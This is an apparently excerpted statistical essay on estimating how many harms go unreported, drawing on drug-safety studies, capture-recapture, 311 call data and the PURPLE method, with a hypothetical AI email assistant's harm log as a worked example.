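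Statistical tests may not reveal the gap either. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* tests for constant reporting by comparing the recorded positives with all cases that appear positive. The test first has to identify the positives among the unmarked cases, and it may miss a kind of harm that nobody has ever reported, so somebody has to examine unmarked uses of C.

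### Reporting that depends on facts outside the log

Even an exact e(x) can give the wrong cost if people report severe and mild harms at different rates. Bekker and colleagues use the term "selected not at random" for labelling that the logged features do not fully explain. Suppose B's 2,000 harms are 1,800 lost newsletters with a cost of 1 each and 200 lost contracts with a cost of 20 each, and the log doesn't store the type of message. The true cost is 5,800. In both cases below, users report 100 of the 2,000 harms, so e is 5% and the corrected number of harms is right:

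| | Newsletters reported | Contracts reported | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users report contracts more often | 36 | 64 | 26,320 |
| Users report newsletters more often | 98 | 2 | 2,760 |

The first case makes B look more than four times as harmful as it is, and the second makes it look less than half as harmful. The second case is plausible for some severe harms, since a person badly injured after following a chatbot's advice may be unable to report the injury.

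If reporting rates differ between users, a correction based on the average rate can become wrong when the users change. Suppose half of B's harms fall on people who report 9% of them and half on people who report 1%, and the log does not distinguish the two groups. The average rate of 5%, which gives each reported harm a weight of 20, is correct for the old log. If the company then sells the assistant only to people like the second group, the same weight will count only a fifth of the harms.

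If the log also stored the type of message, the engineer could give contracts and newsletters separate weights. Severity is harder to log, because a company often learns how bad a harm was only from the report.

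## Estimating how many harms went unreported

Correcting for uneven reporting requires knowing how likely people are to report each kind of harm, which cannot be determined from the log alone. Drug regulators, epidemiologists and city agencies have the same problem, and they use four other kinds of information: a closer look at a sample of users, a second list of the same harms, repeat reports of one event, and a model trained where the records are better. Each can be used to estimate the reporting probability, but only under an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the reports.

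The studies also differ in what they count. Some count every event that followed the use of a product, whatever its cause, and others count only events that somebody attributed to the product. Suppose 1,000 people have a headache after taking a drug, and the drug caused 100 of the headaches. Doctors report 30 of those 100 and 30 of the other 900, so they report 6% of all the headaches but 30% of the ones the drug caused. Dividing the 60 reports by 6% gives 1,000, which is the correct number of headaches but ten times the number of harms.

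### Following a sample of users

The most direct method is to contact some users on a schedule and ask each of them whether anything went wrong. If the sample resembles everyone else, then

e ≈ (reports per dose sold) / (reactions per dose in the follow-up)

Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, made this comparison for a glaucoma drug and a brand of artificial tears. They work for the manufacturer and took the reports from its database. Staff telephoned patients in Peru for the follow-up.

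| | Glaucoma drug | Artificial tears |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions reported, 2017 to mid-2022 | 75 | 26 |
| Daily doses sold | 195 million | 133 million |
| Reactions found by follow-up | 94 | 35 |
| Daily doses in the follow-up | 14,760 | 6,360 |
| Share of reactions reported | 0.0060% | 0.0036% |

By this calculation, the company heard about one in 17,000 reactions to the glaucoma drug and one in 28,000 reactions to the artificial tears. The study calls these shares the "underreporting ratio", although they are the shares that people did report. Both shares are at least a thousand times lower than the 6% of drug reactions that people typically report.

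The type of reaction explains part of the gap. In the follow-up, 76 of the 94 reactions to the glaucoma drug were eye irritation, which the product information already lists. An estimated 0.0019% of eye irritation cases were reported, compared with 0.024% of all other reactions, a share about twelve times as high. Eighteen of the reports on the glaucoma drug described moderate or severe reactions, but every reaction among the 246 patients in the follow-up was mild, so the study cannot estimate what share of moderate or severe reactions people report. Even if 1% of patients had such reactions, a sample that small could include none of them. This method therefore often cannot estimate reporting rates for the harms that matter most for a safety limit, because they are too rare.

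The two halves of the calculation also cover different people. The glaucoma reports came from 13 countries, not including Peru. Contreras-Salinas and colleagues add that patients may not have used every dose sold. The follow-up also lasted at most 60 days. If the drops mainly irritate the eyes in the first weeks, someone who uses them for five years accounts for some 1,800 doses sold but only one spell of irritation. That would make the expected number of reactions far too high, and so the estimated reporting rate far too low.

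The drops also may not have caused everything the callers heard about. Reviewers rated 86% of the follow-up reactions to the glaucoma drug as "probable", but there was no comparison group. Of the 35 reactions to the artificial tears, 26 were burning, which is also a symptom of the dry eyes that artificial tears are meant to treat.

### Matching two lists

Ecologists estimate how many animals there are by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second group. If a quarter of the second group has marks, the first group probably contained about a quarter of the population. Capture–recapture applies this reasoning to lists of harms.

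Suppose N harms happened. The first list has n₁ of them, the second has n₂, and m are on both. If a harm's presence on one list has no effect on its chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list's harms as of all harms:

m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

The reporting probability for the first list is then m/n₂. Suppose users of the email assistant report 50 harmful sessions, an automatic monitor flags 80, and 20 are on both lists. The estimate is 50 × 80 / 20 = 200 harms, of which users reported 25%.

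When few cases match, this formula tends to overshoot, and with no matches it gives no answer at all. Researchers therefore often use Chapman's version, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, applied it to miscarriages after swine flu vaccination in Taiwan. The reporting system had received 16. A database that linked vaccination records to insurance claims contained 135, and six cases were in both:

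17 × 136 / 7 − 1 ≈ 329

The reporting system had therefore received reports of about 5% of the miscarriages. The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from 196 to 553, because the estimate depends on only six matches. With five matches the estimate would be 384, and with seven it would be 288.

The interval can also be much too narrow. One of the two vaccines contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that boosts the immune response. For that vaccine, the reporting system had one miscarriage and the database had 25, including that one. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 25, and the usual variance formula gives zero because every reported case was also in the database. The published interval is therefore 25 to 25, although a single report is little evidence that the database had missed nothing.

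### What dependence between the lists does

The confidence interval assumes that the lists are independent. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) describes dependence with a ratio φ, which is the chance that a case on the first list is also on the second, divided by the same chance for a case missing from the first. Solving for the total gives

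N = n₁ + φ · n₁(n₂ − m)/m

With φ = 1 this is the simple estimator. For the Taiwanese miscarriages it becomes 16 + 344φ:

| φ | Estimated miscarriages | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 188 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 360 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 704 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1,736 | 0.9% |

The three observed counts fit every row equally well, so two lists cannot reveal φ.

Lists often depend on each other because the same people fill in both. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in French hospital data, where the doctors who code the diagnoses often also notify the disease registers. The same cases then appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is too high when being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other. For example, if the email assistant's monitor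 skipped every session that a user had already reported, the two lists would share no cases and Chapman's formula would give 4,130 harms instead of 200.

Dependence can also arise between lists that have no contact. Suppose half of the assistant's 200 harms are obvious and half are subtle:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harms | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Users report | 40 | 10 | 50 |
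| Monitor flags | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| On both lists | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| Estimated harms | 100 | 100 | 138 |

Users and the monitor detect harms independently within each kind, obvious or subtle, so estimating each kind separately gives the right answer. Pooling the two kinds makes the estimate 62 harms too low, because both users and the monitor are more likely to catch obvious harms. An engineer who knew which harms were subtle could estimate each kind separately, but the estimate for subtle harms would depend on the only one that appears in both lists. Separate estimates would still leave out harms that neither users nor the monitor can detect.

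In Taiwan there were reasons to expect some dependence. The database was more likely to include women vaccinated at a doctor's office than those vaccinated at a workplace or school, where staff kept paper records. If doctors at those offices were also more likely to report a miscarriage, the estimate of 329 is too low. Huang and colleagues also say that people were less likely to report miscarriages that happened long after vaccination.

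### Why the corrected risk was below the background rate

The 329 miscarriages among 14,474 vaccinated women give a risk of 2.3%. The background rate in Taiwan was 12.8%, which would mean about 1,850 miscarriages. So even after the correction multiplied the reports by twenty, the vaccinated women seemed to have less than a fifth of the normal risk. Dependence could explain this only if φ was above 5.

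Huang and colleagues suggest three other explanations: many women were vaccinated after the period of highest risk, healthier women were more likely to get vaccinated, and the vaccine may have prevented miscarriages caused by flu. A later report that Huang led for Taiwan's disease control agency allows a check on these. In *H1N1 新型流感疫苗於孕婦使用之安全評估* (a safety assessment of the vaccine in pregnancy), 黃, 湯 and colleagues counted 18,970 miscarriages after a first antenatal visit, 17,972 in weeks 6 to 15 and only 998 in weeks 16 to 19. A loss from week 20 on counts as a stillbirth, so women vaccinated after that point could not, by definition, have a miscarriage, but they were still included in the 14,474.

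We can roughly estimate the effect of timing by assuming that vaccinations were spread evenly over weeks 6 to 40 of pregnancy, and that the miscarriages before week 16 were spread evenly too. A woman vaccinated before week 16 had, on average, about half of her miscarriage risk still ahead of her, while a woman vaccinated later had almost none. Averaged over all the women, about 16% of the risk remained, and 16% of 12.8% is 2.0%. That is close to the corrected figure of 2.3%, so timing alone could explain nearly the whole gap. The real spread of vaccinations may have been different, but the comparison with 12.8% was clearly unfair.

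Protection against flu seems a poor explanation for the vaccinated women's lower risk. The later report compared each woman's risk in the four weeks after vaccination with her risk at other times in the same pregnancy, adjusting for the stage of pregnancy. The ratio was 1.03 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.93). It would have been about 0.18 if the vaccine had cut the risk from 12.8% to 2.3%. This design cancels out stable differences between women, so it cannot measure how much healthier the vaccinated women were, but their health could explain only the small part of the difference that timing does not.

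The 5% reporting rate covers miscarriages after vaccination whatever their cause, because the Taiwanese system accepted any health event that followed a vaccination. The later report found no clear increase in miscarriages, so most of the 329 would probably have happened anyway. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how often people report a miscarriage that a vaccine caused. The one warning sign was that the risk with the adjuvanted vaccine was 3.6 times as high in the first two weeks as at other times. This figure is based on seven miscarriages and its interval runs from 0.92 to 14.24, but the report still advised giving the other vaccine in early pregnancy. The capture–recapture estimate of the risk from the adjuvanted vaccine had been 2.0%, slightly below the estimate for the other vaccine.

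### Kidney injuries in a French hospital

In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* (2022), Rey, Gras and colleagues tried to count only kidney injuries that drugs had caused. A pharmacologist reviewed the records of 1,557 acute kidney injuries at Amiens University Hospital and scored each one on the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions about matters such as timing and earlier evidence about the drug. The researchers then compared the 445 injuries that passed against reports in the national drug-safety database.

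| Where the injury began | Found in records | Reported | Both | Estimated total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 265 | 11 | 8 | 364 | 3.0% |
| Before admission | 180 | 25 | 19 | 237 | 10.5% |
| All | 445 | 36 | 27 | 593 | 6.1% |

Doctors were more than three times as likely to report injuries that began before admission as those that began after it, but this hardly affected the estimated total. Separate estimates for the two groups add up to 601, close to the 593 from the pooled data, because the search of the records found about three quarters of the cases in both groups. Uneven reporting biases the pooled estimate only if the second list is also more likely to include some kinds of cases than others.

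Severity is a more serious concern, because doctors reported 19 of the 93 most severe known injuries (20%) but only nine of the 262 mildest (3%). The search began with the hospital's diagnosis codes, and if staff were also more likely to code severe injuries, the true total is higher than 593. Rey and colleagues could not test whether the lists were independent, but they considered it plausible because the department that compiles the hospital data does not usually report drug reactions. Few matches also make the estimates imprecise. The interval for injuries that began in hospital runs from 235 to 494, which includes totals below the 268 that the researchers had found.

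The Naranjo scale makes this study more relevant to harm than the Taiwanese one, but the study counted any score above zero, including cases where the drug was only a "possible" cause. Kidney injuries often have several causes. If many of the 445 cases were not caused by drugs, and doctors mostly reported the ones that were, the reporting rate for true drug harms is higher than 6.1%.

### A third list or a random one

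The review of French databases recommends at least three sources, because the overlaps among three lists give some information about how the lists depend on each other. It found only one study that had used three. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) used four: UN and other international bodies, governments, aid groups and the media. It started from 1,562 deadly incidents in an International Organization for Migration database, with 25,712 people dead or missing. Its model sorts incidents into hidden types, each with its own chance of appearing in each list and its own pattern of death tolls. This allows for lists that depend on each other and for larger incidents that can be easier to detect.

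They estimate that the database holds 53–72% of the incidents but 62–81% of the deaths, because it is more likely to include large incidents. Dividing the recorded deaths by the share of incidents recorded would therefore overestimate the deaths. But the four lists all come from one database. If its staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency and did not note a newspaper report of it, the overlap between the lists looks smaller than it was. Any estimate, however many lists it uses, also depends on some assumption about the incidents that are on none of them.

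Researchers can make two lists independent by drawing one of them at random. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) covers the case where the other list is voluntary and records only positive results, as a harm log does. The voluntary list then doesn't need to be representative. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions. The researchers must wait until the voluntary list has closed before notifying the people in the random sample, very few of those people may refuse or be unreachable, and the test must identify cases without error. The last condition is hard to meet for AI harms, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from a transcript whether the user lost anything.

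### Counting repeat reports

A single list of reports can be enough to estimate under-reporting if several people report the same event. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studies calls to city services about problems such as fallen trees. Once the first call shows that a problem exists, the rate of further calls shows how readily people report it.

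Their model assumes that once a problem exists, reports arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per day until the city deals with it (a Poisson process). For each incident i, let Mᵢ be the number of reports after the first one, and wᵢ the number of days of observation after it. The estimate is

λ = ΣMᵢ / Σwᵢ

Suppose the city watches three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first call, and receives two, zero and one further calls. Then λ is 3/60, or one call every 20 days, so a new fallen tree would wait 20 days on average for its first report. The chance that anyone reports a problem that lasts T days is

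e = 1 − exp(−λT)

For a tree that lies fallen for 14 days, e is about 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that if the city discarded duplicate reports, it could not distinguish many fallen trees with a low reporting rate from few fallen trees with a high one.

The observation period can end when an inspector arrives, even if repeated calls brought the inspector sooner, but the analyst must not choose the end by looking at what happens afterward. If the period always ended just before the second call, it would contain no further calls whatever the true rate. Liu and colleagues ended the observation period at the inspection or repair, or after 100 days if that came first.

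They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. These are the estimated average delays before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or sidewalk | 111 days | 221 days |

By the formula for e, residents would report 96% of week-long hazards in Manhattan and 80% in Queens. For root problems that lasted 30 days, they would report 24% and 13% respectively. On a finer map, people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at three times the rate of people in parts of Queens. People reported faster in neighbourhoods that were denser or richer, or that had more graduates or white residents. Raw counts would not have revealed these differences, because neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents per tree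 had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates.

The Chicago data covered more than 900,000 requests about streets and water. Residents reported open fire hydrants fastest. Reporting again varied widely between neighbourhoods and was slower where more residents were Black, but some other social patterns differed from those in New York.

A tropical storm in August 2020 was a good test because it brought down many trees at a known time. Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups of incidents than at predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

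The absolute delays are less certain than the differences between places. Most incidents had no second report, a larger share than a steady reporting rate would predict, so the main model treats about two thirds of incidents as ones that could only ever get a single report, perhaps because an inspector had marked the spot. If some of those were instead problems that few people bother to report, the true delays are longer. The method cannot detect a kind of problem that nobody ever reports, because it relies on a first report.

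The method also needs independent witnesses, and Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in an apartment. A deleted contract is private in the same way, because only one user can notice the loss. The method would suit a faulty update that damaged many users' files, if the company kept duplicate complaints and could tell that they concerned the same fault. Even then, repeat reports confirm only that the fault existed. People may report a leaning tree ten times without it ever falling on anyone, so any harm has to be counted separately.

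### Borrowing a model from better records

Where one population has good records and another does not, a model trained on the first can estimate how much the second has missed. Suppose a model flags a share t of harmful interactions and a share f of harmless ones. If the true prevalence is q, it will flag qt + (1 − q)f of everything. Solving for q gives

q = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the email assistant has one customer whose staff check every session. A model trained there flags 80% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. At a second customer it flags 2.58% of sessions, so the estimated share of harmful sessions is (2.58 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 2%. If users there have marked 0.5% of sessions as harmful, they report one harm in four. But suppose the second customer's harmless sessions are more unusual and the model wrongly flags 2% of them. It would then flag 3.56% of all sessions.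 Because harm is rare, this small rise in the false-alarm rate would increase the estimate to 3.2%, although the true share is still 2%.

Bello and colleagues used this formula and a related method in their November 2026 study of collisions with animals. To test whether the methods could detect under-reporting, they took Colorado crashes that police had coded as involving an animal and relabeled some as ordinary crashes. When they relabeled half, they estimated that unrecorded animal collisions made up 1.89% of all crashes, and the true figure was 1.91%. When they relabeled three quarters, the estimate was 2.84% and the true figure was 2.86%.

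These results overstate how well the method works. The estimate depends on the model's scores, which are based on details such as the hour and the number of vehicles. The model was trained on the original labels, so relabeling the crashes afterwards could not change its scores. An agency with poor records would have no such labels to train on.

In a harder second test, Bello and colleagues hid many of the animal-collision labels and retrained the model, so it learned to treat those collisions as ordinary crashes. The hidden collisions still scored higher than about 97% of the crashes labeled as ordinary, and when half the collisions were hidden, the model flagged 86% of the hidden ones. This is useful for deciding which records to check, though many of the flags would be false. Even with complete labels, the Colorado model's best F1 score, which combines the share of collisions found with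 the share of flags that are correct, was 0.62. At that score, if the threshold were set to find 86% of collisions in new records, at most half the flags would be correct. The researchers also hid collisions at random, and they acknowledge that the method gets worse if an agency omits a distinct kind of crash, as users of the email assistant do when they overlook subtle harms.

Transfer between states is the closest test of borrowing a model, and the results were mixed. Models trained on three states estimated the fourth state's rate:

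| State | Coded rate | Estimate from the other three states |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Utah | 4.4% | within one point |
| Iowa | 14% | 1–3% |
| Illinois | 5.3% | almost 0% |

Iowa's police use a shortened form for animal crashes that leaves fields such as weather and lighting blank, so the same kind of crash looks different in Iowa's records. The estimates for Iowa and Illinois are obviously wrong because they are below the numbers already on record. An equally large overestimate would look like severe under-reporting, and no one could detect the error from the records.

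Bello and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against counts of dead animals. In Montana, road crews counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade in which the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions. A sudden change in reporting rules can also make a previously measured reporting rate useless. In 2013, North Dakota began requiring reports only for crashes with injuries or deaths, and its recorded animal collisions fell from 3,488 a year to 133. Even a correct count would cover crashes that involved an animal, not injuries that animals caused.

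A model can also read the text of a record instead of inferring what is missing from it. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) used an AI model to search five million Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. Human readers checked its results and found them almost perfectly accurate, so the model missed few of the pregnancies that officers wrote down. But the reports mentioned at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics, and officers were much more likely to mention a pregnancy when the driver was hurt.

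## Comparing risks when the true rates cannot be recovered

Estimating how many harms went unreported requires information from outside the reports, such as a second list or better records elsewhere. Drug regulators often have no such information. They rarely know how many people took a drug, or what share of its reactions doctors reported. They can still compare one drug's reports with another's, because some of the unknown numbers affect both sides of the comparison equally and cancel.

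### The reporting odds ratio

Suppose doctors start to report hair loss in patients who take a new drug. The regulator sorts every report in its database into four groups:

| | Hair loss | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio is (a/b) / (c/d), or ad/bc. It is above 1 if hair loss makes up a larger share of the new drug's reports than of the rest. A common rule flags a drug and a reaction for review if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 1 and there are at least three or five reports of the pair. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that a stricter limit on the ratio could miss real reactions that the drug makes only slightly more common.

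To see what cancels, let N be the number of people who took a drug and h their chance of a reaction. Suppose also that the reporting probability is a product of two factors, u for the drug and v for the reaction. Each cell of the table then contains, on average,

reports = N(drug) · u(drug) · h(drug, reaction) · v(reaction)

The cells a and b share N and u for the new drug, so both drop out of a/b. In the same way, N and u for the other drugs drop out of c/d. Dividing one result by the other removes v, which leaves

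odds ratio = [h(new, hair loss) / h(others, hair loss)] / [h(new, other) / h(others, other)]

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, derive that under-reporting biases the ratio only if people report a particular combination of drug and reaction more or less often than each one's separate reporting factor would predict.

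This leaves the drug's relative risk of hair loss divided by its relative risk of everything else. A drug that caused every reaction ten times as often as other drugs would therefore have a ratio of 1 for each reaction. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argue that the ratio can estimate a relative risk if the analyst chooses the comparison reports carefully. That means comparing hair loss with reactions that the drug neither causes nor prevents, so that the second bracket in the formula equals 1.

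### How publicity creates a false signal

Suppose 100,000 people take the new drug and a million take the older ones. In both groups, 1% lose hair and 10% have some other reaction. Doctors are four times as likely to report a reaction to the new drug as the same reaction to an older one, and half as likely to report hair loss as any other reaction.

| | True reactions | Share reported | Reports | Reports after publicity |
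|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, hair loss | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 200 |
| New drug, other | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 800 |
| Older drugs, hair loss | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Older drugs, other | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Odds ratio** | **1** | | **1** | **5** |

The new drug has four times as many reports of hair loss per user, so a regulator who compared reports per user would wrongly suspect it. The odds ratio correctly shows no increased risk. If a television programme then warns that the new drug makes hair fall out, and doctors report 20% of hair loss cases among its users instead of 4%, the ratio rises to 5, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 6.4. This increase is due to notoriety bias, since the drug is still no more likely to cause hair loss than the others.

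How often people report real hair loss also depends on the drug that caused it. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that chemotherapy often causes hair loss, but people rarely report it because they accept it as part of a necessary treatment. Terbinafine, an antifungal often taken to improve the look of nails, seldom causes hair loss, but people report it relatively often.

Publicity can also raise reporting of all of a drug's reactions, which distorts comparisons much less. In March 2007, about two million people watched a Dutch programme that questioned the preventive use of statins, which lower cholesterol. Van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues found in *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (2010) that patients sent 251 reports about statins in the four months after the programme, up from 30 in the four months before. Reports about other drugs rose only from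 303 to 353. The odds ratios for individual reactions before and after the programme had a correlation of 0.83.

That correlation is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because it would be just as high if every ratio had doubled. The mix of complaints is more informative. Muscle pain appeared in 34% of statin reports before the programme and 44% afterwards, and joint pain rose from 10% to 19%. For six other complaints that the programme mentioned, van Hunsel and colleagues found no significant change, but the numbers were small. Memory problems went from 4 of 154 reports to 16 of 251, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

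Lawsuits can distort a ratio far more. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) examines American reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. For the antiviral drug tenofovir disoproxil, the ratio was 157.9 in all reports but 6.33 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers were listed as the source of 5,937 of the 7,027 cases. Removing the reports listed under lawyers does not fully correct for this, because most reports that lawyers solicit arrive through consumers.

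### Masking and changes over time

A notorious drug can also hide a real signal for another drug, which regulators call masking. Suppose the new drug causes three times as much hair loss as the others and has 120 reports and a ratio of 3. If one of the older drugs then becomes notorious for hair loss and attracts another 900 reports, c rises from 100 to 1,000 and the new drug's ratio falls to 0.3. An analyst who suspects masking can leave the notorious drug out of the comparison. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (2026), a study of four large databases, excludes reports that involve COVID-19 vaccines from its signal analyses, which removes one likely source of masking.

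Reporting also changes as a drug ages. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2019) describes the Weber effect, in which reports increase for about two years after a launch and then decline. A rise in reports doesn't show that a drug has become more dangerous. But if reporting of all the drug's reactions changes in the same proportion, the change cancels in the odds ratio.

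The effect of a change in reporting rules may not cancel out when two drugs are compared. Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, found that German reports almost doubled from 2017 to 2018, while reports of non-serious reactions rose 3.7-fold. They suggest that new reporting obligations may be part of the reason. Non-serious reactions would make up a larger share of the reports for a drug launched after such a change than for older drugs, whose reports also cover years when people seldom reported these reactions. This would look like a signal for the new drug even if it caused no more of them. Comparing only reports from the same period avoids this, but leaves fewer reports to compare.

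### Why a signal is neither a rate nor proof of cause

The number of users cancels in the odds ratio, so the ratio cannot show how common a reaction is. A drug could have a ratio of 5 whether it makes one user in ten lose hair or one in a million. Researchers sometimes forget this. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, Kei and Uesawa (2025) write that aspirin had the "highest incidence" of gut injury among the painkillers they studied, though they acknowledge that incidence cannot be calculated from these reports.

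The illness that a drug treats can also raise the ratio. Among 9,822 Dutch reports on patients over 50, van der Heijden and colleagues found a ratio of 1.58 between diuretics, which help the body shed water, and signs of heart failure. Doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so many of these patients probably already had it.

Comparing two odds ratios can remove some of these distortions. The odds ratio for diuretics and heart failure was 1.29 in patients who took no anti-inflammatory painkiller and 3.04 in those who did. If doctors over-report heart failure with diuretics to the same degree in both groups, the distortion cancels, and the association really is about 2.35 times as strong with the painkiller. That fits earlier evidence that these painkillers make diuretics less effective. The estimate could still be wrong if doctors consider the interaction common knowledge and don't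 report it.

Even experts find it hard to identify the cause of harm in a single case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) describes a trial of a diabetes drug in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing who had received it. Three of the five patients had taken a placebo. The paper also follows a 2011 signal linking GLP‐1 receptor agonists to thyroid cancer. Larger and better-designed studies of health records have generally not confirmed the link, but one analysis of trials found a higher risk, so the question is not fully settled. Regulators rightly treat such signals as a reason to investigate.

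### Comparing groups with PURPLE

The odds ratio compares kinds of harm, but sometimes the question is which group of people suffers more of one harm. Shanmugam and Pierson developed a method called PURPLE for conditions that doctors often miss, such as intimate partner violence. Doctors diagnose only about a quarter of those cases, and the share differs between racial groups. PURPLE estimates how many times as common a condition is in one group as in another, even if neither rate can be found. It makes three assumptions:

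1. Every recorded case is real.
2. Within a group, every real case has the same chance of being recorded.
3. People with the same features have the same chance of having the condition, whichever group they belong to.

With h(x) for the chance of harm and e(g) for the reporting probability in group g, the recorded rate is

P(z=1|x, g) = e(g) · h(x)

Since the marks alone cannot separate the two factors, PURPLE learns h(x) only up to an unknown multiplier k. But a group's prevalence is the average of h(x) over its members, so the multiplier cancels:

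q(a) / q(b) = (average of k·h(x) in group a) / (average of k·h(x) in group b)

Suppose the email assistant serves business users and home users. For both groups, deleting messages in bulk does harm 6% of the time, and deleting a single message does harm 1% of the time. Business users report 10% of the harms they experience, and home users report 50%.

| | Business users | Home users |
|---|---|---|
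| Sessions with a bulk deletion | 60% | 20% |
| Recorded harm, bulk | 0.6% | 3% |
| Recorded harm, single | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Recorded harm, all sessions | 0.4% | 1% |
| True harm, all sessions | 4% | 2% |

The log makes home users look worse off, although business users suffer twice as much harm. PURPLE would estimate from the log that bulk deletions have six times the recorded rate of single ones in both groups. If a single deletion counts as one unit of risk, business users average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 units and home users average 2, which gives the correct ratio. Unlike many PU methods, PURPLE does not require any situation in which harm is certain.

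Shanmugam and Pierson offer two checks on the assumptions. The first fits an unrestricted model that allows features to affect the marks differently in each group. If this model predicts new marks better than PURPLE, at least one assumption is wrong. The second tests PURPLE's predicted probabilities in each group separately. Among both business and home users, about 1% of the sessions that PURPLE gives a 1% chance of a mark should have one.

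Some errors pass both checks. Suppose all users notice harm from bulk deletions only a third as often as harm from single ones. Bulk deletions would seem twice as risky as single ones, instead of six times as risky, and PURPLE would estimate a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2. The recorded rate would still be a group factor times a feature factor, so no one could detect the mistake from the log.

The third assumption can also fail without any visible sign. Shanmugam and Pierson argue that if the worse-affected group also has a higher risk at the same features, PURPLE will still identify that group and will only understate the difference. PURPLE does understate the difference in their simulations, but it can also pick the wrong group. Suppose every deletion is three times as risky for business users because their messages matter more, and the shares of bulk deletions are swapped, to 20% for business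 users and 60% for home users. The true harm rates are then 6% for business users and 4% for home users. PURPLE would attribute the threefold difference in risk to reporting and estimate that business users suffer half as much harm as home users.

PURPLE works well when its assumptions hold. In tests on artificial data, of the four methods without access to the true labels, only PURPLE recovered the ratio both when the features separated ill from healthy people perfectly and when the two overlapped. Shanmugam and Pierson then used the diagnoses in real hospital records to simulate who had a disease. Some of the other methods gave ratios more than four times too high, while PURPLE stayed accurate across different reporting rates. But they made the simulated disease follow the same rule in each group, so these tests don't show how often real data meet the assumptions.

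The researchers also applied PURPLE to about 448,000 comments from news websites, which annotators had rated for toxicity. They marked a comment as toxic if most of its annotators called it toxic, and grouped comments by the identities mentioned. PURPLE estimated the highest rates of toxicity in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people. Nobody knows the true rates, so this ranking can't be tested directly. PURPLE's assumptions are also doubtful here, because annotators probably miss veiled insults more often than slurs, and a majority can wrongly call a harmless comment toxic.

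Among comments not marked as toxic, those with the highest PURPLE scores had more annotators who had called them toxic, though not a majority. PURPLE had not used those minority votes, so this pattern suggests that it can find harms that the labels miss.

### What a ratio can do for a safety limit

A reliable ratio is enough to rank behaviours by risk. If bulk deletions are six times as risky as single ones, the assistant can avoid them where it has a choice, even if nobody knows either rate. The ratio can also direct audits. If harm is twice as common in business sessions as in home sessions, reviewers who want examples of harm should start with business sessions. An audit of one group also helps to estimate the rate in the other. With the same ratio, if reviewers find harm in 2% of home sessions, the estimate for business sessions is 4%.

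Neither the odds ratio nor PURPLE can show which of the assistant's two ways of deleting messages, A or B, is more harmful. A shows users a list of what it deleted, which makes them more likely to report lost messages but not problems such as slow loading. This distorts the odds ratio in the same way as publicity about one reaction to one drug. If an engineer treats A and B as groups, PURPLE's third assumption is that they are equally harmful in the same situation, so PURPLE can't be used to test whether they are.

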